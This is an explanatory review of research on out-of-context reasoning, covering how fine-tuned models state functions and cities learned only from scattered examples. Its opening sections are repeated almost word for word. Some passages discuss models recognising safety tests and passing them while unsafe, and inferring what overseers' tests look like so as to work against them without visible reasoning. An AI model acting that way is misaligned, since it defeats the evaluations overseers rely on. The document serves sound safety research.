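# How language models state functions and facts they learned only from examples

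## What it means for a model to state a rule it was never told

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. This sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with access to the weights, or to a developer's training service, can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Researchers have fine-tuned models on many examples that follow a rule, without stating the rule in any of them, and found that the models can sometimes answer correctly when asked in plain words what the rule is.

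Suppose the rule is a function f, and the examples are pairs of an input and its output. If one training document contains the pair (6, 20), f(x) could be x + 14, 3x + 2, or any of infinitely many other functions of the form ax + b. Of these two, only x + 14 also fits the pair (7, 21), and only 3x + 2 also fits (7, 23). If each pair is in its own document, neither document alone is enough to identify the function. A model that later states it has either combined the documents in some way or made a lucky guess.

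An easy way to let a model combine the two pairs is to put both in the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it. Picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The model can also write out its working before it answers, which is called chain of thought. In the experiments discussed here, the prompt contains the question but no pairs, and the model must answer without writing out its working first, so whatever it knows about f must come from its weights.

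For these experiments, out-of-context reasoning means that a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning when neither the reasoning nor its premises appear in the prompt. In the inductive kind, the model infers an unstated fact, value or function (the latent) from evidence spread across many training documents and uses it in a different kind of task.

### The formal setup

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) formally defined the inductive kind in *Connecting the Dots*. A task consists of a latent z, drawn from a set Z of possible latents, and two generators that depend on z. The training generator φ_T produces the training set D of fine-tuning documents d₁, …, dₙ. The evaluation generator φ_E produces the test questions Q.

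In the small case above, Z is a set of functions and z is the function x ↦ x + 14. The training generator picks a random integer and writes a short document giving the value of f at that integer. The evaluation generator writes questions about f, such as what it computes or which input it sends to 20.

The definition requires that the model can do well on Q only by learning z from D, and that no document from D appears in the prompt. The questions must also differ in form from the training documents and call on skills from pretraining. This last condition separates the phenomenon from ordinary generalization. A model that has seen f(6) and f(7) and correctly predicts f(8) is still doing the task it was trained on, whereas writing "x + 14" is a different task, with no examples in the fine-tuning data.

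The experimenters refer to the latent by a meaningless codename so that the questions don't give it away. For functions, the codename is a random string of six lowercase letters, and for cities it is a label such as "City 50337". A reflection question asks directly for the latent, for example "What function does f compute?" Treutlein and colleagues never fine-tuned on reflection questions.

A model asked to define an unknown function may well answer x + 14 some of the time by chance, whatever its fine-tuning. To account for this, Treutlein and colleagues compared how often the model gave the correct definition when asked about the right codename with how often it gave the same definition when asked about another function's codename. They trained the model on 19 functions at once, so if it always answers with one of the 19 definitions, the second rate averages 1/19, or about 5%. A score well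 above that means the model has linked the definition to the codename. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions in the experiment, and in a companion task it could name Paris from a list of distances.

### Target, learned and stated functions

Such an experiment involves three functions, which may differ. The target function is the one the experimenters used to generate the training data. The learned function is the mapping the fine-tuned model follows when it predicts outputs. The experimenters find it by giving the model inputs and recording its outputs. The stated function is the definition the model gives when asked.

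The learned function can differ from the target even when the model makes no errors in training. The training inputs in the function experiment ran from −99 to 98, and many functions equal x + 14 on that range but not elsewhere. The function the model states can differ from both the target and the learned function. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues summarized their work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and one of them examined a model fine-tuned on 1.75x in the comments. Its predictions were good between −100 and 100 but went wrong below −100. Its definitions, sampled repeatedly, included multiplication by 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 15.72.

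The usual score on a reflection question compares the function the model states with the target function. A model that has learned the wrong function and describes it perfectly therefore counts as a failure, while a model that states the target function but makes predictions that follow a different one counts as a success. Testing whether a model's statement is a reliable guide to what it has learned requires comparing the stated function with the learned one.

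Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned models to choose between products on behalf of fictitious characters, each with hidden numerical weights on attributes such as price or size. They distinguished the target weights from the learned weights, which they estimated statistically from the model's choices, and from the weights the model reported. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the same distinction and measure the gaps with two correlations. "Decision performance" is the correlation between learned and target preferences, and "faithfulness" is the correlation between learned and reported ones. For a good part of its training, a model with 32 billion parameters followed the rule well but described it badly. At an early checkpoint, decision performance had already reached 0.82, while faithfulness was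 only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

### How the concept developed

The term "out-of-context" comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases. Some training documents linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and others contained questions and answers about the alias. Correct links improved the model's answers to new questions about "xyz", even though the prompt didn't include the link. The first version of the paper called this out-of-context learning. The paper's main finding was that models come to absorb more from sources that have proved reliable, and the team later changed its terminology to emphasize this.

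In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. A model reasons out of context if a training document influences its output on a prompt, and the connection between the two takes real understanding to see. They were concerned with situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognize whether it is being tested or used. A model that had read about a safety test in pretraining might recognize the test and pass it without being safe.

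In a toy version of this, they fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, for instance that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, though the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed when the training set repeated each description in the same words. When it included hundreds of paraphrases of each description, they could act on a single fact and partly succeeded at combining two. Varying the wording has been standard since, and Treutlein and colleagues also generated many versions of each document.

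In the Pangolin experiment, the training documents contain the facts that the model has to use. No document in Treutlein and colleagues' training sets contains the latent, so the model has to infer this general fact from many particular observations before it can use it.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer by a co-author of the Berglund and Treutlein papers, defines out-of-context reasoning as any case where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model has before it. For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born might immediately answer "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined her birth year, 1989, with that year's winner without writing either fact down. The primer also counts long arithmetic done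 without written steps. This makes its definition broader than the one given above, because the prompt contains every number and only the working is missing. Evans's slides for a 2023 talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, were closer to the narrow sense. In them, the premises "A" and "A implies B" appear in separate training documents, and the prompt contains only the question of whether B is true.

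Evans notes that there are other definitions of out-of-context reasoning, and they differ in substance. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, define it as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even those with no causal link. By this definition, a model that draws a false conclusion from its fine-tuning uses the same ability as one that draws a sound conclusion. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, require that the axioms (a < b and b < c, say) appear only in training, then test whether the model accepts a < c. Their analysis suggests that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. Evans allows for something similar in the inductive cases, where a model may find the latent because it encodes the data compactly.

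"Reasoning" may not be the right word for this. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post argued that pretraining already gives a model a concept of, for example, "x − 176", and that fine-tuning only connects the codename to it, so everything the model then says about f is something it could already have said about x − 176. One author accepted this as a possible explanation, but pointed out that the models predict the training data much more reliably than they answer questions about the latent. If fine-tuning simply activated the right concept, one might expect performance on the two to be more closely linked. I wouldn't put much weight on the word, since it doesn't change what the experiments measure.

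## What it means for a model to state a rule it was never told

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with access to the weights, or to a developer's training service, can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Researchers have fine-tuned models on many examples that follow a rule, none of which state the rule, and then asked the models in plain words what the rule is. The models sometimes answer correctly.

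Suppose the rule is a function and each example is an input paired with its output. One training document contains the pair (6, 20). This pair fits x + 14, 3x + 2, and infinitely many other functions of the form ax + b, because it only requires that 6a + b = 20. A second pair would narrow the choice. Of the first two functions, only x + 14 fits (7, 21), and only 3x + 2 fits (7, 23). If each pair is in a separate document, neither document alone identifies the function, so a model that later names it has either combined the documents in some way or made a lucky guess.

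An easy way to let a model combine the two pairs is to put both in the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it. Picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The model can also write out its working before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. The fine-tuning experiments prevent both by leaving the pairs out of the prompt and requiring the model to answer the question at once. Any information it uses about f must then come from its weights.

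For these experiments, out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion that requires reasoning when neither the reasoning nor its premises appear in the prompt. In the inductive kind, the model infers an unstated fact, value or function (the latent) from evidence spread across many training documents and uses it in tasks of a different kind.

### The formal setup

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) formally defined the inductive kind in *Connecting the Dots*. A task consists of a latent z, from a set Z of possible latents, and two generators that depend on z. The training generator φ_T produces the fine-tuning documents d₁, …, dₙ that make up the training set D. The evaluation generator φ_E produces the test questions Q.

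In the small case above, Z is a set of functions and z is the function x ↦ x + 14. The training generator picks a random integer and writes a short document giving the value of f at that integer. The evaluation generator writes questions that ask, for example, what f computes or which input f sends to 20.

The definition requires that a model can answer the questions in Q well only by learning z from D, and that no document from D appears in the prompt. The questions must also differ in form from the training documents and require skills from pretraining. This last condition separates the phenomenon from ordinary generalization. A model that has seen f(6) and f(7) and correctly predicts f(8) is still doing the task it was trained on. Writing "x + 14" is a different task, and the fine-tuning data contains no examples of it.

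The questions must refer to the latent without giving it away, so the experimenters use a meaningless label called a codename. For functions it is a random string of six lowercase letters, and for cities it is a label such as "City 50337". A reflection question asks for the latent directly, for example "What function does f compute?" Treutlein and colleagues never fine-tuned on these questions.

A correct definition could still be a lucky guess, because a model may sometimes offer x + 14 when asked to define an unknown function, whatever its fine-tuning. To account for this, the team compared how often the model gave the correct definition when the question used the right codename with how often it gave the same definition when the question used another function's codename. They trained the model on 19 functions at once, so if it always answers with one of the 19 definitions, the second rate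 averages 1/19, or about 5%. If the first rate is well above the second, the model has linked the definition to the codename. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions in the experiment, and in a companion task it could often name a city from distances alone.

### Target, learned and stated functions

Such an experiment involves three functions, which may differ. The target function is the one the experimenters chose to generate the training data. The learned function is the mapping the fine-tuned model follows when it predicts outputs, which the experimenters find by giving the model inputs and recording its outputs. The stated function is the definition the model gives when asked a reflection question.

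The function a model learns can differ from the target even when the model makes no errors in training. In the function experiment, the training inputs ran from −99 to 98, and infinitely many functions match x + 14 on that range but differ from it elsewhere. The function the model states can differ from both the target and the function it learned. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues summarized their work in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and in the comments one of them examined a model fine-tuned on 1.75x. Its predictions were good between −100 and 100 but went wrong below −100. When sampled repeatedly for a definition, it gave answers that included multiplication by 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 15.72.

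Reflection questions are usually scored by comparing the function a model states with the target function. On that score, a model fails if it has learned the wrong function and describes it perfectly, and passes if it gives the textbook definition of the target but predicts something else. To test whether a model's statement is a reliable guide to what it has learned, an experiment has to compare the stated function with the learned one.

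In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices on behalf of fictitious characters, each with hidden numerical weights on attributes such as the size of a condo or the height of its ceilings. They distinguished these target weights from the learned weights, which they estimated statistically from the model's choices, and from the weights the model reported. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses the same distinction to define two measures. "Decision performance" is the correlation between learned and target weights, and "faithfulness" is the correlation between learned and reported weights. At an early checkpoint, a model with 32 billion parameters already followed the rule well but described it poorly, with decision performance at 0.82 and faithfulness at only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint,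 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

### How the concept developed

The term "out-of-context" comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases. Some training documents linked an alias to a name (for example, "xyz" to Cleopatra), and separate documents contained questions and answers about the alias. Correct links improved the model's answers to new questions about "xyz", even though the link was not in the prompt. The first version of the paper called this out-of-context learning. The paper's main finding was that models come to absorb more from sources that have proved reliable, and the team later changed its terminology to emphasize that finding.

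Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, borrowed the term and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. A model reasons out of context if a training document influences its output on a prompt when the connection between the two is not obvious and takes real understanding to see. They were concerned about situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognize whether it is being tested or deployed. A model whose pretraining included descriptions of a safety test might recognize the test and pass it while remaining unsafe.

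Their experiment was a toy version of this. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, for instance that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. Then they asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, though the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed when the training set repeated each description in the same words. With hundreds of paraphrases of each description, they could act on a single fact and had partial success combining two. Treutlein and colleagues applied this finding by generating many wordings of each document.

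In the Pangolin experiment, the training documents state the facts, and the model has to use them. In *Connecting the Dots*, no training document states the latent, so the model has to infer this general fact from many particular observations before it can use it.

Owain Evans, a researcher at Truthful AI and UC Berkeley who co-authored both the Pangolin and the function experiments, gives a current definition in a short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). The primer counts as out-of-context any case where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and the reasoning is not in the context window, the text the model has before it. For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born might reply "Camilo José Cela" at once. It has presumably combined two facts, her birth year (1989) and that year's winner,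 without writing either down. The primer also includes long arithmetic with no written steps. In that case the prompt contains every number and only the working is missing, so this definition is broader than one that also keeps the premises out of the prompt. Evans's slides for a 2023 talk, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, were closer to the narrow sense. In their example, the premises "A" and "A implies B" are in separate training documents, and the prompt asks only whether B is true.

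Other definitions differ in substance. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) defines out-of-context reasoning as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, even concepts with no causal link. By this definition, a model uses the same ability whether it draws a sound or a false conclusion from its fine-tuning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa et al., 2025) requires that the axioms (such as a < b and b < c) appear only in training, then tests whether the model accepts a < c. Its analysis suggests that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. Evans allows for something similar in the inductive cases, where a model may arrive at the latent because it encodes the data compactly.

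"Reasoning" may not be the right word for this. A commenter under the post by Treutlein and colleagues argued that pretraining already gives a model a concept such as "x − 176", and that fine-tuning only connects the codename to it. Any statement the model then makes about f is one it could already have made about x − 176. A co-author accepted this as a possible explanation but noted that the models predict the training data much more reliably than they answer questions about the latent. If fine-tuning only activated the right concept, one might expect performance on the two tasks to match more closely.

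### Why it matters

This ability is interesting partly because people could learn from what models state. A network may pick up regularities in its data that nobody has written down and that nobody can find just by looking at the weights. Plunkett and colleagues describe two established ways to find out what drives a model. Researchers can vary its inputs and observe its outputs, as a psychologist would, or trace what its internal parts do, as a neuroscientist would. Plunkett and colleagues add a third way, which is to ask the model. In the best case, a model fine-tuned on measurements of a poorly understood process could state the relationship it relies on.

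Asking a model what it learned might also help with auditing. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post on the ideas of a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks, describes a game in which one researcher modifies a network and another has to work out the modification using only interpretability tools. A reflection question asks the model itself to solve much the same puzzle. Researchers can check its answer against a target in the experiments, but they would have no target in the uses people hope for, where the answer would be useful only to the extent that the function the model states matches the one it learned.

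Treutlein and colleagues started from the other motive, a worry that a model might learn a dangerous fact even if developers deleted every training passage that states it. The model might infer the fact by combining indirect evidence from the remaining documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Developers could not trace the fact to any single passage, and if the model didn't write out its reasoning, a monitor would have no steps to inspect.

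So far, deleting text seems to work better than this worry might suggest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked this knowledge and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore it, though they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text down to single words and parts of words. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams, so the remaining hints were evidently not enough for the models to reconstruct the subject. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

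These are small models, however, and losing a whole subject differs from failing to infer one fact that the remaining documents jointly imply. The method of deletion also matters. Rathi and Radford note that if the sensitive words remain in the context, a model may form useful representations of them even if it isn't trained to predict them. Replacing the words with a placeholder avoids this but makes the text somewhat less coherent.

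The worry extends to models that work against their overseers. Developers test models with staged temptations and lie detectors, and public writing describes these methods in general terms without giving the exact prompts. A model would have to infer what a test looks like from these descriptions, without visible reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues thought this unlikely for the models of 2024, because the tasks in their own experiments were simple and the results were brittle. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also found that the models it tested had only a limited ability to combine separately learned facts. Those judgments are now dated. Evans describes later results on multi-step internal reasoning as a notable update on past work. A model can also use an inferred fact without putting it into words, so a wrong answer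 to a reflection question does not establish that the model lacks the fact.

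## Learning functions from number pairs and writing them down

In the function experiment, GPT-3.5 learned from short Python programs. Each program called a function with a meaningless name and printed the result, and the model had to supply the printed value. The team behind *Connecting the Dots* wrote the documents as Python because this improved performance in early trials. One program reads:

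```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The correct output is −19. The codename "kwoats" stands for dividing by 4 and rounding down, so −75 gives −18.75 and then −19. The program also imports a second function, "adarnq", but never calls it.

### The training documents

The team chose 19 functions that take an integer. Most return an integer, two return fractions, and two return True or False. For eight of the functions, the team added extra training of a different kind. In the table, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and x mod 3 is the remainder when x is divided by 3.

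| Kind of function | Plain pairs only | Plain pairs and extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | |
| Addition | x + 5 | x + 14 |
| Subtraction | x − 1 | x − 11 |
| Multiplication | −x, 3x | 4x |
| Integer division | ⌊x/3⌋ | ⌊x/4⌋ |
| Modulo | x mod 2, "x is even" | x mod 3 |
| Comparison | "x is at least 3" | |
| Multiplication by a fraction | 1.5x, 1.75x | |
| Affine (multiply, then add) | | 3x + 2, −5x + 3 |
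| Maximum | | max(x, −2) |

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new codenames and documents each time. It used only codenames that split into exactly three tokens (the chunks into which a model divides text), so that differences in splitting would matter less. Every document began with the same instruction to act as a "superintelligent python interpreter" and return the exact output of the code. Fine-tuning trained the model to predict each program's output but not the program itself. The programs varied in form; for example, half stored the input in a variable before calling the function.

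Each fine-tuning run made one pass through 96,000 documents. About half, or 48,000, were plain pairs like the one above. For each pair, the team picked one of the 19 functions and one of the 198 integers from −99 to 98 at random. There are 19 × 198 = 3,762 possible combinations, so each appeared about 13 times on average.

With this much repetition, the chance that a given combination never appeared is about e^−12.8, or three in a million, so the model almost certainly saw all 3,762 combinations. It could have predicted every output between −99 and 98 by memorizing a table. The "held-out" programs that tested its predictions in this range only reworded pairs it had already seen. Accurate predictions there are therefore weak evidence that the model learned a function. Stronger evidence has to come from inputs outside the range or from the definitions the model writes.

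### Extra training for eight functions

The other 48,000 documents used only the eight functions in the right-hand column of the table, which the team called "augmented". These documents came in three equally common forms:

- The program adds an integer to a function's output or subtracts one from it. One program prints 17 + okzfyc(−46). The answer is −40, because "okzfyc" is x − 11.
- The program adds or subtracts the outputs of two functions.
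- The program feeds the output of one function into another. One program applies "klmyfm" to 5 and then "ckhtts" to the result, and prints 8. The functions are x mod 3, which gives 2, and 4x, which turns 2 into 8. The 2 never appears in the document.

The team wanted to test whether the model could combine functions it had seen only separately, but the task was too hard for the model without examples, so the team added these documents. This is the only task in the paper that the team used for both fine-tuning and testing.

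The extra training weakens the claim that a model can define a function from input-output pairs alone. A third of the augmented documents use one function and the rest use two, for a total of 80,000 uses, or 10,000 for each of the eight augmented functions. Every function also has about 2,500 plain pairs, so the augmented functions appeared about five times as often as the other 11. The augmented documents also put codenames inside formulas, as in 17 + okzfyc(x). This is a small step towards writing a formula for the function itself, although no document contains a definition. Chaining also gives functions inputs outside the usual range, since −5x + 3 can pass values as high as 498 to the next function.

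The 11 functions that appeared only in plain pairs give a cleaner but still imperfect test. The model was trained on the augmented documents at the same time, which may have taught it to treat codenames in general as things to calculate with. Only a fine-tune without those documents could rule this out.

### The reflection questions

To ask about a function, the team sent the model a line of Python that imported only that function, followed by a question. They used four kinds of reflection question.

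The free-form question asks for a definition of the function as a lambda expression, Python's notation for a function without a name. For 3x + 2, a correct answer is "lambda n: 3 * n + 2". The team scored each answer by running the code and checking its outputs on a range of inputs, so "n + n + n" and "n * 3" are equally good definitions of 3x. There is no partial credit. If the function is x + 14, an answer of x + 13 scores zero, the same as an answer that isn't a function.

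The team sampled five answers to each of 2,000 free-form prompts. It used temperature 1, so the model chose words in proportion to the probabilities it gave them instead of always choosing the most likely one. The score is the share of correct answers, which estimates the probability that the model gives a correct definition. A score of 0.5 on a function could mean that every fine-tuned model gets it right half the time, or that half the models always get it right and the others never do.

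The other three questions are multiple choice, with five options in random order. The wrong options come from the other functions in the experiment. The options are lambda expressions in the code version and descriptions such as "Integer division by 4" in the plain-language version. In the function-class version, they are kinds of function, such as subtraction or comparison, so the model can answer correctly without knowing any of the constants. For all three questions, the team read the probability of the correct letter directly from the model's output.

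Multiple choice is a weaker test of whether a model can state a function, because the question supplies the candidates. Suppose the options include x + 14, x − 11 and 1.5x. A model that can predict f(50) = 64 could in principle check each option against that value and reject all but x + 14. It would have to do this without writing anything down, but it wouldn't need to have a definition beforehand. A free-form question has no options to check, so the model has to produce the operation and the constant itself.

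The team also asked several questions that require the model to use a function without defining it, such as finding an input that gives a given output.

### The shuffled-codename baseline

As a baseline, the team used the rate at which the fine-tuned model gives the same definition for other codenames. They did not use GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning because it often refuses to define an unfamiliar function, so almost any fine-tuned model would beat it.

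This baseline is the average probability that the model gives a particular definition when asked about a particular codename, taken over all pairings of the 19 codenames and 19 definitions. If the model always gives one of the 19 definitions, the probabilities for each codename add up to 1, so they average 1/19. The average over all the codenames is therefore also 1/19.

This is true even if the model tends to give one particular answer. A model that replies "x + 14" to every question scores 1 on x + 14 and 0 on the other 18 functions, for an average of 1/19. Its baseline scores are the same, so it doesn't beat the baseline on any function.

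The measured baseline can be lower than 1/19 (0.053) for two reasons. First, the model sometimes gives an answer that isn't among the 19 definitions. Second, the average may leave out the 19 cells where codename and definition match. In that case, if the model always answers from the list, the baseline is (1 − s)/18, where s is the model's average score. A model that ignores the codename has an s of 1/19, so its baseline is still 1/19, but for a model that has learned the functions, the baseline falls as s rises. A lower baseline is easier to beat, so it is more cautious to compare a free-form score with 1/19.

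### What GPT-3.5 could define

*Connecting the Dots* reports that the fine-tuned models gave a correct definition on the free-form question with an average probability of 0.43, against a baseline of 0.03. They chose the correct description on the plain-language question with a probability of 0.74, against a baseline of 0.20. They also beat the baseline on the code and function-class questions, and they could find inputs from outputs and, less reliably, chain functions together. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±0.05 for the free-form score and ±0.03 for the plain-language score, and reflect variation between the ten fine-tunes, not between functions.

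The free-form score is far above chance, even against the stricter figure of 1/19. But more than half of the answers were wrong, on functions that a schoolchild could identify from a few pairs.

Some of the gap between 0.43 and 0.74 comes from lucky guesses among the five options. If the model recognizes the correct description in a fraction k of cases and otherwise picks at random, then k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.74, so k is about 0.68. This suggests that in about a quarter of cases the model can recognize a description of the function but does not write a correct definition. The estimate is crude, since a model that has learned only that a function returns fractions can rule out most of the options.

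Results varied widely between functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They could define most of the simple functions but struggled with the affine ones, although Treutlein, Choi and colleagues list 3x + 2 among the functions GPT-3.5 could define, along with x + 14, ⌊x/3⌋ and 1.75x.

The models struggled with both affine functions even though these were in the augmented group and appeared about five times as often as x − 1, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the cause. The models may have struggled because an affine definition needs two correct constants, and the scoring gives no credit for getting only one right. The functions x − 1, ⌊x/3⌋ and 1.75x appeared only in plain pairs, so a model can learn to define a function without any augmented documents about it. This removes much of the concern about the extra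 training.

I would not read much into the ranking of individual functions. The team warns that these results are noisy and that another set of fine-tunes or a slightly different setup might change them. For instance, 1.75x is on the list of successes, even though a single fine-tune produced the wrong definitions of it described earlier.

### Definitions and predictions outside the training range

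The team also tested predictions on inputs beyond the range of the plain pairs, up to 199 in either direction, because a model that had only memorized a table of those pairs would have no entries there. If the models used the same rule to write definitions and make predictions, one might expect the fine-tunes that predicted a function well on these inputs to define it well too.

In the comments on the Alignment Forum post by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between out-of-range accuracy and correct definitions, across all combinations of fine-tune and function. This means that one score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The result is some, but not strong, evidence that predicting and defining are separate abilities. The correlation could be low simply because one score hardly varies, as would happen if most of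 the out-of-range predictions were nearly perfect. Both scores also measure agreement with the target function, so the correlation does not directly test whether a model's definition matches its own predictions.

### Pairs in the prompt instead of in training

The team also tried putting the documents in the prompt. They gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 model 10, 100 or 200 plain pairs relevant to the question and did not let it reason in writing. The model beat the baseline on every kind of question but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. It answered questions about the functions roughly as well with 10 pairs as with 200.

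From this comparison, the team concluded that models probably learn the functions during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model could instead recall memorized pairs when it receives a question and work out the rule then, but GPT-3.5 does this poorly even with 200 pairs in its prompt, so it is unlikely to do better with pairs it has to recall.

These results don't show that fine-tuning is generally the better way to teach a model a rule. The team picked tasks that would show what fine-tuning can do and did not try to improve the prompts. In preliminary trials, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at learning from the prompt.

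### Functions with large constants

GPT-3.5's pretraining data must have included functions like x − 1 and 3x many times, both as definitions and as lists of values. One objection to the experiment is therefore that the model only recognizes these functions. The team replies that recognizing a function would still require several documents, because each one contains a single pair, and it ran another experiment to address the objection.

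For this one, the team used 20 functions that each add or subtract a constant, drawn at random from between −1000 and 1000. They include x + 44, x − 279, x − 851 and x + 883. The team also widened the input range to −1999 to 1998. With the old range, x + 883 would give outputs only between 784 and 981, and x − 851 only between −950 and −753, so the size of an output would nearly identify the function. The wider range makes the outputs of different functions overlap more.

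It also makes memorization much less useful. With 20 functions and 3,998 inputs, there are 79,960 combinations. The setup was otherwise the same, so about 48,000 documents would have been plain pairs, or 0.6 for each combination. At that rate, about 55% of the combinations never appear as plain pairs, so a memorized table would have no entry for them.

The models could still write correct definitions, even for functions with large constants, such as x + 883. A random guess at an integer between −1000 and 1000 would be right about once in 2,000 tries, and x + 883 is not a common example in textbooks or code. The objection therefore fails if it means that the model can only name functions it has often seen defined.

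However, x + 883 is a weak example because it is one of the 14 functions, out of 20, that the team gave extra training. The functions x − 851 and x − 551 are better test cases because they appeared only in plain pairs.

A more serious limitation is that all 20 functions have the same form. Once a model has learned that every function adds or subtracts a constant, it can find the constant from one document. If f(100) = 983, the constant must be 883. In the main experiment, a document like this would not settle whether the function adds, multiplies or does both. The results with large constants show that GPT-3.5 can find and write down an unfamiliar number, but not that it can do so with an unfamiliar formula. A function such as 37x − 412 would test that more directly, and GPT-3.5 already had trouble with 3x + 2 and −5x + 3.

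Using large constants does not answer one version of the objection. The commenter who argued that fine-tuning only connects a codename to an existing concept pointed out that GPT-4 can discuss x − 176 with anyone who types it in, so it can already represent the function, whether or not the function was in its training data. The same is presumably true of GPT-3.5 and x + 883.

### Later repeats

These 2024 results come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The team did not run the function task on GPT-4 because fine-tuning it was too expensive. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the other four tasks, which suggests that a larger model would define more of the functions, but this is a guess.

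Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) appear to have run the only later repeat, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. When they fine-tuned the model by training small weight matrices added to all its layers, it had almost no success at describing functions, but it could describe 3x + 2 when they trained such an addition in a single early layer.

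A March 2026 reading list by Evans names four works on inductive out-of-context reasoning, and only Wang and colleagues repeat the function task. No one seems to have published a repeat on the larger models of 2025 and 2026, so the score of 0.43 is a poor estimate of how well a current model would do. Newer models are much better at mathematics, which ought to help, but Gemma 3 is newer than GPT-3.5 and could describe a function only when researchers fine-tuned it in certain ways.

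## Inferring a city, a coin's bias and hidden bits from scattered clues

A few number pairs are enough to identify any function in the main experiment. The other four tasks in *Connecting the Dots* have different kinds of latents, and for some of them a single document reveals much less. In Locations, the latent is a real city that the model already learned about in pretraining. In Coins, it is a probability, which no number of flips can determine with certainty. In Parity Learning, it is a set of bits (values that are either 0 or 1), and the model is given only sums of them. In Mixture of Functions, it is a pair of functions with no codename.

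| Task | Latent | Training documents | GPT-3.5 models | GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Five cities | 25,225 | 10 | 5 |
| Coins | Biases of four coins | 6,000, each seen four times | 24 | 8 |
| Parity Learning | Values of eight bits | 32,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixture of Functions | Two functions out of five | 6,000 | 20 | 10 |

### Locations

Every document in this task begins with an instruction that the model works for a GPS company, which has given each city an ID. This identifies "City 50337" as a city, so the model only has to infer which one. The five hidden cities are Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The team chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 tends to name a famous city even when the data point to a smaller one nearby.

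Each document gives either the distance or the compass direction between a hidden city and another city, usually a known one. In one document, Santiago is 11,800 km from City 50337. In another, City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. The team added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, converted half of the distances to miles, and rounded them to the nearest hundred. The error stops the model from recognizing a city by an exact figure it memorized in pretraining.

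A single distance leaves many candidates. The points 11,800 km from Santiago form a circle, and an error of up to 200 km either way widens it into a ring covering about 3% of the Earth's surface. A second distance leaves only the places where the two rings overlap, typically two separate patches, and a third distance or a compass direction can rule out one of them. A known city close to the hidden one would make the task trivial, since a large city 20 km from Versailles can only be Paris. The team therefore used only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

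For each of the five hidden cities, the team picked 500 known cities and wrote five versions of the distance question and five of the direction question per known city, which makes 5,000 documents. Another 45 documents compare the hidden city with the other hidden cities or with itself, so the total for all five is 25,225.

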